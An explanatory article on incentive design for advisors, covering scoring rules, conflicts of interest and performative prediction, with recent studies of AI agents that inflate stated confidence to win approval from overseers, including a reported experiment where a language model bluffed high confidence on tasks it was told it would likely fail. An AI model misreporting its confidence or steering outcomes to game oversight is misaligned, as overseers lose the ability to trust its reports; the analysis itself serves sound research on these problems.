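# Does rewarding an AI advisor for accurate predictions or good outcomes remove its bias?

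## Advisors, bias and two ways to pay for advice

An advisor is biased when it would gain from a decision other than the one that is best for the person it advises. Brokers, doctors, consultants and AI systems can all be biased in this way. One proposed remedy is for the person seeking advice to reward the advisor for accurate forecasts, or for decisions that turn out well, in the hope that the reward outweighs the advisor's other incentives.

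Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that must choose between investing in solar and in wind energy and wants expert advice first. Suppose the company asks an engineer who has studied the sites but also owns a business servicing wind turbines. The company is the principal, which asks for advice and makes the decision, and the engineer is the advisor. The servicing business gives the engineer an outside stake, which is something to gain from a particular decision apart from any pay for the report. An AI system can have an outside stake too. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, point to recommender systems that optimise for engagement and sales assistants that optimise for purchases. For such a system, the place of money is taken by a reward signal, a number that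 training pushes the system to increase.

A fee can't remove the engineer's stake in the turbine business, but it can change which report serves the engineer best. In that sense, it removes the bias if it makes the honest report the most profitable one. But the fee is also a new interest, and a badly designed fee can give even a disinterested advisor a reason to misreport or to interfere with the events it is forecasting. Such a reason is a payment-made bias, and a scheme that corrects the bias from an outside stake may still create one.

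### How an outside stake blurs advice

Without any payment, the engineer's advice is cheap talk, meaning a message that the engineer can send without penalty and the company cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information such a message can carry. In the simplest version of its model, ω is the best share of the budget to spend on wind. The engineer knows ω, but the company knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The company picks a share a, and its loss is (a − ω)², while the engineer's loss is (a − ω − b)². The engineer therefore always wants the company to overshoot the best share by a fixed amount b, which measures the engineer's outside stake.

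Complete honesty cannot last here. Wolitzky (2024) shows why in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, using four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. An engineer who knew that the best share was 0 would want the company to choose 3/16. If the company believed every report, telling the truth would put the decision 3/16 away from what the engineer wanted, while reporting 1/4 would put it only 1/16 away. The engineer would therefore report 1/4, and the company, foreseeing this, would stop believing the reports.

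The engineer can still convey some information by being vague. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium the advisor in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. When all states are equally likely, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. The lengths must add up to 1, which limits the number of intervals to the largest whole number N for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Hasani Balyani and colleagues list this maximum for four levels of bias: seven intervals when b is 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. When b is 0.25 or more, a single interval covers the whole range, so the advice is worthless.

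At b = 0.12 the engineer has two usable messages, "low" for a best share below 26 per cent and "high" for one above it. The company responds with the middle of the interval, 13 or 63 per cent. An engineer who knows that the best share is exactly 26 per cent would like 38, which is 25 points away from either response. The engineer does better by saying "low" when the best share is below 26 per cent and "high" when it is above, so the company can believe either message.

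Nobody is deceived in this equilibrium. The company knows b and allows for it, so its decisions are right on average, but they are less precise because the advice lacks detail. Its average squared error is about 0.035, compared with zero under full information and 0.083 with no advice. The engineer bears the same loss plus b², and so would also prefer, on average, that finer reports were credible. All this depends on the company knowing b. If it underestimates b, it will discount the advice too little and can be misled.

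The principal can recover the lost detail by paying for it. In *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) let the principal promise a payment that depends on the advisor's message. Some payment schedule always gets the advisor to reveal the whole truth. In the example, the payment is 2b(1 − ω), which is highest for the reports that hurt the turbine business most. With b = 0.12, the company would pay 0.12 on average, in the same units as its losses, which is more than the 0.083 it would lose by deciding with no information. Krishna and Morgan prove that paying for full honesty is never the principal's best contract, whatever the bias. When all states are equally likely, the best contract pays for exact reports over at most the lowest quarter of the range and pays nothing for vague ones.

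Their principal has to pay for the message because they assume that no contract can refer to the true state, which a third party might find hard to verify even afterwards. Often, though, both sides can later see how things went, such as whether the wind farm made a profit. This allows two other ways to pay for advice. The company can ask for a forecast and pay according to its accuracy, or ask for a recommendation and pay according to its result, for instance with a share of the profit.

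### Paying for accuracy

Even if the engineer had no turbine business and cared only about the fee, the way the company pays could create a bias. The company asks for the probability that a wind farm will be profitable in its first year. A tempting scheme pays the engineer in proportion to the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If the engineer believes that the chance of profit is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. Reporting certainty of profit earns 0.70 on average, so the engineer earns more by exaggerating.

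A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster expects to earn at least as much by reporting its actual belief as by reporting anything else, and strictly proper if it expects to earn less from every other report. Chen and colleagues point out that a flat fee of $5 is proper, since no lie increases it, but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

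The quadratic score is strictly proper. It equals twice the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the outcomes. For a forecast of 0.7 for profit and 0.3 for loss, the squares sum to 0.58, so the forecast scores 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 after a profit and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 after a loss. For an engineer who believes the probability of profit is 0.7, the possible reports compare as follows.

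| Report | Score after a profit | Score after a loss | Average at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Reporting 0.9 gains a little when the farm makes a profit and loses a great deal when it does not. The quadratic score differs only in scale and starting point from the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Another strictly proper rule pays the logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that this is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text. They also discuss proper scoring rules as a possible objective for an "oracle AI",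 a system that makes forecasts and does not pursue goals of its own.

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a single description covers them all. Leonard Savage gave it in 1971, building on work by John McCarthy, and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous version. For a yes-or-no event, draw any convex curve G, that is, one that sags between its end points, over the probabilities from 0 to 1. A forecaster who believes q and reports p should then expect to earn

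S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p),

where G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. This is the height, above the point q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so the forecaster can do no better than to choose the line that touches at q itself, which means reporting q. Every proper rule has such a curve, apart from technical exceptions, and the rule is strictly proper exactly when the curve has no straight stretches. The flat fee of $5 corresponds to a horizontal line. For the quadratic score the curve is G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², and the 0.9 row of the table comes out as 0.82 + 1.6 × (0.7 − 0.9) = 0.50.

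Paying for accuracy and paying for outcomes are related. In *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, Dawid and Musio (2014) show how to construct a proper scoring rule from almost any decision problem. The principal takes the action that would be best if the forecast were right, and the forecaster bears the resulting loss. The forecaster can't expect to gain by misreporting its beliefs, because an honest forecast leads to an action that it expects to be at least as good as any other. The construction assumes that the action does not affect the quantity being forecast.

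### Why predictable events pay more

The height of the curve G at q is also what an honest forecaster whose belief is q expects to earn. Under the quadratic score, this is 0.50 at a belief of 0.5, 0.58 at 0.7, 0.82 at 0.9 and about 0.98 at 0.99. An engineer with a predictable wind farm can therefore expect to earn nearly twice as much as an equally honest and careful engineer with an unpredictable one.

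Dawid and Musio separate the two influences on pay, using the Brier score as a penalty that the forecaster wants to minimize. For a belief q and a report p, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The engineer who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 expects a penalty of 0.21 + 0.04. Reporting 0.7 would remove the 0.04 but not the 0.21, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The rule is therefore neutral about reports, in the sense that no false report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, but it is not neutral about the world, because the forecaster expects a smaller penalty when the event is more certain.

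Changing the formula does not remove this. The principal can add any payment that depends only on the outcome and the rule stays proper, because the advisor's report does not affect that payment. But the addition only tilts the curve, which must still bend for the rule to be strictly proper. Meteorologists have tried to correct for the difference between easy and hard situations by comparing a forecaster's score with that of a simple reference forecast, such as the historical average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier version the gain from misstating a forecast fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

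A principal will sometimes want to keep the bend in the expected-score curve, because it also rewards an advisor for learning. Suppose an engineer starts at even odds and can run a test that will move the belief to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The test raises the engineer's expected score from 0.50 to 0.82. McCarthy (1981), in a letter recalling his 1956 paper on the problem, describes paying a weatherman so that he would both state his real probabilities and carry out the experiments his client would want. A weatherman cannot affect the weather, so he can raise his expected score only by learning more about it. An advisor with some control over the event can also raise the score by making the event nearly certain to happen, or nearly certain not to, and the gain is exactly as large as if the advisor had become equally certain through learning.

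### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An advisor may be able to influence an outcome through its forecast alone. A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation system that names the fastest route after a concert. So many drivers take that route that it stops being the fastest. Sometimes people make a prediction in order to change the outcome. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and each pupil who graduates as a result makes the prediction look less accurate.

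What counts as an honest forecast is then unclear, because the advisor's belief depends on the forecast it is about to announce. Oesterheld and colleagues use the fixed point as their standard, meaning a forecast that still matches the advisor's belief after the advisor announces it and people react. In their example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the numbers they choose, announcing a probability of 30 per cent reassures some depositors and lowers the true probability to about 25 per cent, so the forecast is wrong as soon as it appears. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points.

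All three are honest by this standard, but the expected quadratic score is 0.82 at 10 per cent and at 90 per cent, and only 0.52 at 60 per cent. The expected score is therefore the same for a bank that will probably survive as for one that will probably fail, although depositors would prefer the first, and it is lower for a bank whose fate is uncertain.

### Three tests for a payment scheme

A principal can check three things to find out whether a scheme has removed an advisor's bias. One is whether the advisor does best by reporting honestly, given both its pay and its outside stake. If the report can change the event, an honest report must be a fixed point, meaning a prediction the advisor still believes after announcing it.

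Another goal is the best recommendation, meaning advice that leads the principal to the action that is best for the principal, given what the advisor knows. Honest forecasts do not guarantee this. An engineer can give an accurate probability for the wind farm but say nothing about solar, and the company may then invest in the wrong one. A dishonest forecast can also lead to the right investment, as when wind is the better choice and an engineer inflates its chances from 0.7 to 0.9. But the inflated figure does harm if the company later relies on it to decide how much to borrow.

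The last test is whether the advisor has a reason to steer events, meaning that it would gain by making some outcomes more likely than others, through its forecasts or by any other means. A principal could welcome some steering. An advisor with a share of the profits has a reason to make the wind farm succeed, which the company also wants if it cares only about profit. An advisor paid for accuracy has a reason to make the outcome predictable, and it would earn as much from a predictable failure as from a predictable success.

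## An advisor paid for accuracy who also wants a particular decision

Under a strictly proper score, an engineer who cares only about the score does best by reporting honestly. But the engineer with the turbine business also cares what the company does with the forecast. The effect of this second interest is easiest to see when the report cannot change the event, as with the weather. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor choosing between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The mayor asks the local forecaster for the probability of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. The mayor will find out whether it rained whichever venue is chosen, so can always score the forecast.

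Suppose the mayor pays the forecaster by the quadratic score and rents the hall if the forecast is 0.5 or more, and the kickback is worth 0.02 in the same units. Under this score, a report that differs from the forecaster's belief by d lowers the expected payment by 2d². A forecaster who believes 0.45 therefore loses 0.005 on average by reporting 0.5, but gains 0.02 from the kickback. Lying is profitable for any belief between 0.4 and 0.5, while below 0.4 the expected loss is larger than the kickback. Without the score, the forecaster would get the mayor to rent the hall whatever the forecaster believed, so the score limits the bias to beliefs less than ten percentage points below the threshold.

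The mayor could keep the threshold secret. Boutilier points out that this weakens the temptation to misreport but doesn't remove it, because a forecaster who thinks the threshold is probably near 0.5 will still raise forecasts that fall just below 0.5.

### Charging the advisor for the decision it wants

Boutilier's remedy is to pay a proper score and subtract whatever the advisor gains from the decision. The mayor deducts 0.02 from the forecaster's pay whenever the ceremony goes to the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, and the score is all that is left to maximise. In symbols, the payment is

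S(r, x) − b(d, x),

where S is the proper score for report r and outcome x, and b is what the advisor gains from decision d when the outcome is x. The deduction can depend on the outcome because the stake sometimes does. In the version of the paper published in 2012, Boutilier replaces the forecaster with the head of a company division, who predicts demand for a new product. The division head gains influence if the company develops the product, but loses some if it fails.

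Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty optimal has this form. A principal who ignores the advisor's stake in the decision therefore cannot correct for it by choosing a different scoring rule.

An advisor who faces a deduction may prefer to say nothing. With a kickback of 0.02, the forecaster would still give a forecast, because an honest one earns at least 0.5 on average. But suppose the kickback is 0.6, and the forecaster thinks there is an even chance of rain and expects the mayor to rent the hall without advice. The forecaster would then get 0.6 by staying silent and only 0.5 in total by forecasting honestly, so the mayor would have to add a flat fee of 0.1 to get a forecast. To be sure that the advisor takes part, the principal may have to pay as much as the largest difference between the advisor's gains from any two decisions. Boutilier concludes that the scheme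 suits advisors whose interests in the decision are small compared with the principal's or roughly aligned with them, and employees who cannot refuse to answer.

### What the principal has to know

The forecaster does not need to know the mayor's threshold, because the mayor can announce the score, promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, and reveal the decision later. But the mayor must know the size of the kickback.

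If the kickback is really 0.03 and the mayor deducts 0.02, the forecaster still gains 0.01 from the hall and will overstate the chance of rain by up to 0.07 to get it. Without the deduction, the overstatement could reach 0.12. The deduction removes two-thirds of the stake but less than half of the distortion, because the penalty for a misstatement grows with the square of its size. If the kickback is only 0.01, deducting 0.02 reverses the bias: the forecaster loses 0.01 from the hall and will understate the chance of rain.

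Boutilier shows more generally that if the principal knows each of the advisor's gains to within δ, the advisor can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the principal places its estimate at the same point in every range, such as the middle. Misreporting harms the mayor less than its size suggests, because a false forecast matters only if it crosses the threshold, and near the threshold the park and the hall are almost equally good. Boutilier therefore suggests a score that penalizes errors most heavily around the thresholds where a wrong decision would do serious harm.

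Asking the advisor to declare its stake does not solve the problem. Boutilier mentions early results with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that a principal who always takes the decision that looks best cannot, in general, get the advisor to report both its stake and its forecast truthfully.

### When a report earns permission to act

Overseers of AI systems face a version of the mayor's problem. A coding agent states how confident it is that a change will work, and an overseer uses the figure to decide whether the agent may proceed without human review. If training has rewarded the agent for accurate confidence and also for getting permission, one report earns two payments. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse this case on the assumption that the principal cannot deduct anything. Training has already fixed the rewards, and the principal can choose only the approval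 rule q(r), which is the probability of approving a proposal when the agent reports a chance of success r. An agent that believes the chance is p picks the report that maximises

γ q(r) − β(r − p)²,

where γ is the value of approval to the agent and β is the weight on accuracy. The squared term is the expected cost of misreporting when the score is squared error. It is half the loss under the quadratic score, and other proper scores put a different measure of distance in its place.

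Only the ratio γ/β affects the agent's choice. The examples below set it at 0.04, so the agent values approval as much as the accuracy it would lose by misreporting by 0.2. The model also assumes that the principal can score reports on proposals it turned down. If the principal cannot, the decision rule can give even an agent with no outside stake a reason to misreport.

The principal wants to approve a proposal only if its chance of success, p, is high enough. If an approved success is worth 10 to the principal, an approved failure −5, and doing the job without the agent 4, then approval is better when 10p − 5(1 − p) > 4, or p > 0.6.

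### Why good selection and honest reports conflict

The first rule to consider sets the chance of approval equal to the report, so a report of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of approval. Exaggerating by d gains the agent 0.04d through the higher chance of approval and loses it d² through lower accuracy. The agent does best by exaggerating by 0.02. Every report is therefore 0.02 too high, except that beliefs above 0.98 are reported as 1. This does little damage to the information, since anyone who knows the ratio can subtract 0.02 to recover the agent's belief.

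The rule selects badly, though. It approves 32 per cent of proposals with a 30 per cent chance of success and refuses 8 per cent of those with a 90 per cent chance. No other affine rule (one whose graph is a straight line) can separate good proposals from bad ones perfectly either. If a rule sometimes approves reports below 0.6, agents with beliefs in that range can get the same chance of approval without penalty by telling the truth, and some bad proposals go through. A rule that separates perfectly must therefore never approve a report below 0.6. A straight line that is zero from 0 to 0.6 is zero all the way to 1, so an affine rule that meets this condition approves nothing.

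Subtracting the 0.02 before deciding does not help. If the principal approves only proposals whose corrected figure is above 0.6, approval no longer rises linearly with the report, and agents will respond to the new rule.

Any rule that separates the proposals will have a slope or a jump somewhere, and agents near it gain by misreporting. Where the rule is smooth, a small lie again brings a gain proportional to its size and a loss proportional to its square, so for a small stake the inflation is about half the ratio times the slope of the rule. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that honesty is best for every belief only if the chance of approval does not depend on the report. They also prove that, as long as perfect selection is possible, the principal's best rule is never affine. The principal's own best policy therefore causes the misreporting, which is what "endogeneity" in their title refers to.

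This result counts against Boutilier's passing suggestion that a principal might get honest forecasts by deciding partly at random, favouring the better option without always choosing it, if the score was curved enough. Randomness removes the jump at the threshold, and more curvature reduces the misreporting. But with a smooth score, some agents will still gain by shading their reports as long as those reports affect the chance of approval.

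An agent doesn't have to work out where its interest lies for this to happen. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study policy-gradient training, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earned more reward. They show that, for a broad class of models scored by squared error, a model that starts out reporting its confidence honestly will drift away from honesty under this training. They also ran an experiment with 540 configurations, using a reward to pick the best of several outputs from a language model. All five predictions they tested held, and they held again on two further families of models.

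### The reserve report

The principal can select well without honest reports. Suppose it approves only reports at or above a bar. Any agent whose belief is within 0.2 below the bar will inflate its report to reach it, because doing so lowers its expected accuracy reward by at most 0.04. If the principal wants to approve only agents with beliefs of at least 0.6 and sets the bar there, agents with beliefs of 0.4 and above will get through. Setting the bar at 0.8 gives the selection it wants.

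| Agent's belief | Bar at 0.6 | Cost of reaching 0.8 | Bar at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | reports 0.35, refused | 0.2025 | reports 0.35, refused |
| 0.45 | reports 0.60, approved | 0.1225 | reports 0.45, refused |
| 0.55 | reports 0.60, approved | 0.0625 | reports 0.55, refused |
| 0.65 | reports 0.65, approved | 0.0225 | reports 0.80, approved |
| 0.75 | reports 0.75, approved | 0.0025 | reports 0.80, approved |
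| 0.90 | reports 0.90, approved | 0 | reports 0.90, approved |

The agents that lie have bad proposals under the lower bar and good ones under the higher bar. Lovén and Tarkoma call 0.8 the reserve report, the report at which an agent exactly at the break-even point loses as much accuracy pay as approval is worth to it. Here the reserve report r satisfies (r − 0.6)² = 0.04. With the bar at 0.8, the principal approves the same proposals as if it could observe the agents' beliefs, even though every agent with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 misreports.

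The principal can calculate the reserve from its own break-even point, the ratio, and the scoring rule, without knowing how common good proposals are. With the logarithmic score and the same break-even point of 0.6 and ratio of 0.04, Lovén and Tarkoma calculate a reserve of about 0.73. A principal that kept the bar at 0.8 under that score would refuse good proposals with chances of success between 0.60 and about 0.68, because their agents would expect to lose more from the score by exaggerating enough to clear the bar than they would gain from approval.

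False reports do no harm if the principal uses them only to approve or refuse, but they will mislead others who take the number at face value, such as a clinician who reads it as a probability or an insurer who bases a premium on it. An agent who reports 0.8 may believe the probability is anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Because different beliefs produce the same report, the clinician and insurer can't correct the inflation by subtracting a constant, as they could under the one-for-one rule.

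To get both honest reports and good selection, the principal would have to charge the agent exactly γ for each approval, which is the same as Boutilier's deduction. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that when a reserve exists, this charge improves the reports without changing the decisions. They add that an AI agent with no budget and with rewards already fixed by training cannot pay it.

### How steep the approval rule must be

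With a bar at 0.8, the principal rejects a report of 0.799 and approves one of 0.800. A principal may prefer to let the chance of approval rise gradually, and Lovén and Tarkoma work out how gradual the rise can be. At each report r above the break-even point of 0.6, the chance of approval must be worth no more than the expected accuracy reward a break-even agent would lose by reporting r. Otherwise, agents just below 0.6 would exaggerate too. This limits the chance of approval to (r − 0.6)²/0.04, which reaches 1 at the reserve, 0.8, with a slope of 10. Any rule that stays within the limit and still reaches full approval at 0.8 must have a slope of at least 10 somewhere. They call this minimum the critical slope, and for squared error it is 2 divided by the distance from the break-even point to the reserve.

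An approval rule that rises in a straight line from no approval at a report of 0.7 to certain approval at 0.8 has a slope of exactly 10, and it selects as well as the bar. A rule that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 is half as steep and selects less well. Under it, agents near the break-even point inflate their reports by 0.1, which leaves approval uncertain. A proposal with a 58 per cent chance of success is approved 40 per cent of the time, and one with a 62 per cent chance is approved only 60 per cent of the time. These errors are concentrated near the break-even point, where they do the principal little harm. When the slope is only slightly too shallow, the loss is proportional to the cube of the shortfall in slope, so halving the shortfall cuts the loss to about an eighth.

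### When the stake is unknown, variable or too large

Selection is perfect only if the ratio is 0.04. With the bar at 0.8, the real cut is 0.8 minus the square root of the ratio, which in this case is 0.6. If approval is worth more to the agent than the principal thinks, and the ratio is actually 0.09, the cut drops to 0.5 and bad proposals get through. If the ratio is 0.01, the cut rises to 0.7 and the principal turns away good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the ratio depends on the agent's training and that the overseer has to estimate it.

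The model offers one way to estimate the ratio. When every agent has the same ratio, all those whose estimates fall between the real cut and the bar report the bar instead. A large sample of reports would therefore show a gap between the two, with a width equal to the square root of the ratio. Outcomes give weaker evidence, because the number of observations needed to detect an inflation grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting an inflation of 0.02 takes about a hundred times as many observations as detecting one of 0.2.

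This method fails when the stake varies between cases. Suppose the ratio is 0.01 for minor repairs to a program and 0.09 for major rewrites. A principal who can tell them apart can set two bars, at 0.7 and 0.9. If the principal cannot tell them apart and keeps a single bar at 0.8, they will approve a rewrite with a 55 per cent chance of success and refuse a repair with a 65 per cent chance. Approval then depends partly on how much the agent wants it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) addresses the wider problem of AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown to the principal. Its theory builds on the asymmetry that an agent can hide an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks.

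A stake can also be too large for the score to outweigh. Under squared error, reporting the maximum of 1 lowers the expected score of an agent with the break-even belief of 0.6 by (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If the ratio is 0.25, all agents with beliefs of 0.5 and above will claim certainty, and no bar can keep out the bad proposals among them. Lovén and Tarkoma propose shrinking the prize by approving claims of certainty only some of the time. Approving them with a probability of 0.16/0.25, or 64 per cent, returns the cut to 0.6, but the principal loses 36 per cent of the good proposals. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because its penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, but it is of limited use when there is a limit to what the advisor can lose.

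Their model covers a single report, but an advisor that wants further work might protect its reputation. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) examine how well reputation keeps an advisor honest when there is no accuracy score. In their model, an AI agent earns a fee each time a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds, and the user learns how good the agent is only by delegating. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-period game. If the user believed every report, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could bluff safely.

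They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this way of reporting destroys 68 per cent of the gains from delegation, mostly by losing information that even a user who understood the agent's strategy could not recover. The experiment shows how strongly an outside stake can distort a model's reports when only reputation restrains it, but it does not test how much an accuracy score would have helped.

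A principal who can influence training can reduce the distortion by giving accuracy more weight, but with diminishing returns. When the decision depends on whether the report clears a bar, the largest lie is the square root of the ratio of the advisor's stake to the weight on accuracy. Cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore takes four times the weight, and no finite weight brings it to zero. The advisor still misreports whenever it gains more from the decision than it loses in accuracy reward. To remove the incentive, the principal must deduct an amount equal to the stake, which requires knowing the stake.

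## Paying for accuracy when the forecast changes the event

Unlike the mayor's weather forecast, many forecasts change the events they describe. A strictly proper score can then bias even an advisor with no outside stake. Suppose the engineer has sold the turbine business and cares only about the quadratic score. The company publishes the engineer's forecast for the wind farm, and a higher forecast leads lenders to offer cheaper loans, which make a profit more likely.

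Oesterheld and colleagues model this with a function f. If the advisor announces the probability p, it believes the event will then have probability f(p). They assume that the advisor knows f and the principal does not. An advisor who wants the highest expected score picks the p that maximises S(p, f(p)), so it considers both how accurate the forecast will be and how the forecast will affect the event. An honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. At least one exists if f has no jumps, and exactly one exists if every change in the forecast changes the event's probability by no more than some fixed fraction of that change.

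### How exaggeration pays

Suppose the wind farm's chance of profit is f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p when the advisor forecasts p. The chance then rises from 42 per cent at a forecast of 0 to 72 per cent at a forecast of 1. The only honest forecast is 0.6, because f(0.6) = 0.6, but a different forecast earns the advisor a larger expected reward.

| Forecast | Chance of profit once announced | Expected score |
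|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.5700 | 0.5000 |
| 0.600 | 0.6000 | 0.5200 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.5245 |
| 0.750 | 0.6450 | 0.5200 |
| 0.900 | 0.6900 | 0.4840 |

Suppose the engineer raises the forecast from 0.6 by a small amount d. The true chance rises by 0.3d, which makes the event more predictable. The curve G, which gives an honest forecaster's expected score, has a slope of 0.4 at 0.6, so the extra predictability adds 0.12d + 0.18d² to the expected score. But the forecast is now 0.7d above the true chance, and the quadratic score subtracts 2 × (0.7d)², or 0.98d², for that error. The net gain is 0.12d − 0.8d². As with the approval rules, a small lie raises the expected score, and here the gain is largest at d = 0.075.

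The engineer overstates the chance of profit by about five percentage points, which raises the expected fee by less than 1 per cent. The payment itself causes this bias, since an engineer on a flat fee would have no reason to overstate the chance.

The direction of the error depends on how people react. When a forecast tends to fulfil itself, as here, the advisor reports a chance further from even odds than the honest forecast. If the fixed point were 0.5, G would be flat there and a small exaggeration would gain nothing. When people act against a forecast, the advisor moves it towards even odds instead. With f(p) = 0.78 − 0.3p, the honest forecast is again 0.6, but the best-scoring one is about 0.58, which raises the true chance to about 0.61. This error is smaller because the true chance moves in the opposite direction from the forecast, so the scoring penalty for inaccuracy grows faster.

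The gap between the best report and the true chance grows quickly as the forecast's influence increases. If the fixed point stays at 0.6 and the slope of f rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the best report rises from 0.675 to 0.8, although the true chance is then only 0.68. Once the slope reaches about 0.44, the engineer's best report is that a profit is certain.

### How large the error can be

At a fixed point, the expected score changes with the forecast at a rate of G′(p) × f′(p), the slope of the expected-score curve times the slope of f. The honest forecast can score best only if one of these slopes is zero, which would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any smooth strictly proper score and any number of outcomes. If f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth distribution, then with probability one no forecast that gives every outcome some chance is both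 a fixed point and the best-scoring report. They also show that every strictly proper score fails to make honesty optimal for some f with a single fixed point, including cases where the world dampens the forecast's effect.

They then bound the error. For two outcomes, the gap between the best report and the truth is at most

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The first factor is the forecast's influence on the event. G′ measures how much the advisor gains from a more predictable event, and G″, the bend in the curve, measures how heavily the score penalises a false report. The two sides are equal when the best report is strictly between 0 and 1. In the wind example, both equal 0.3 × 0.7 / 4 = 0.0525, the engineer's exact error.

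Under the quadratic score, the right-hand side is the influence multiplied by the distance of the report from 0.5. A company that knows only that the influence is at most 0.3 can therefore tell from a report of 0.675 that the true chance is within 5.25 percentage points of it. The error can be largest when the advisor reports certainty, where it can reach half the influence. For example, if f(p) = 0.55 + 0.3p, the honest forecast is about 0.79, but the advisor scores best by reporting 1, which makes the true chance 0.85.

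The logarithmic score has a lower ceiling of about 0.22 times the influence, or 6.7 points instead of 15. The difference appears mainly near certainty, where the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence severely. It barely matters in the original wind example, because the engineer reports about 0.67 under the logarithmic score too.

A company that knew exactly how much the forecast influenced the outcome could work backwards from 0.675 to the true 0.6225. It would have to keep the corrected figure private, because lenders who saw it would respond to that number instead. A company that knew nothing about the influence could compare forecasts with results, but it would need about 340 similar wind farms to distinguish a gap of this size from chance at two standard errors.

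To measure the errors in less simple cases, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes under a version of the quadratic score. For each outcome they drew a random probability distribution, and the true distribution was the average of the five, weighted by the forecast. They generated 1,000 worlds and dropped 52 in which the search for the best report took longer than two minutes. They measured the distance between the best report and the truth as the square root of the summed squared errors. In the remaining 948 worlds, this distance averaged 0.100, which is about how far off an advisor would be after putting seven percentage points too many on one outcome and seven too few on another. The median was 0.076, and in a quarter of the worlds the distance exceeded 0.138.

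Forecasts influence outcomes more in these worlds than at the wind farm. The line fitted to the results implies an average influence of about 0.56, so the average error should not be taken as typical of forecasting in general. The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even spread over the outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). Advisors therefore had more to gain from distortion where the honest forecast was already uneven.

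### How people respond to a prediction

Whether these errors matter in practice depends on the slope of f, which depends on how people respond to predictions about themselves. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies of this response, with 1,305 participants, based on a thought experiment called Newcomb's paradox. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the participant will take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone.

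In the first study, 41 per cent of participants gave up the sure dollar when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the shares were 42 to 45 per cent with the AI and 15 per cent without it. In a third study, which used everyday scenarios such as a job interview, participants made the equivalent choice in 27 per cent of cases with an AI prediction, 37 per cent with a human expert's prediction and 11 per cent with none. Participants in these studies did not know what the prediction was, but they changed their behaviour because they thought one had been made.

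The fourth study comes closest to the function f, because the content of the prediction varied and participants learned it after each round. In this study, 201 people played five rounds. The supposed AI predicted "only Box B" every time for one group and "both boxes" every time for the other. The share taking only Box B stayed about level in the first group and fell steadily to 31 per cent in the second. The prediction policy never changed, but accuracy rose from 50.7 per cent in the first round to 59.2 per cent in the last, so an advisor paid for each correct prediction would have earned about a sixth more in the last round without learning anything.

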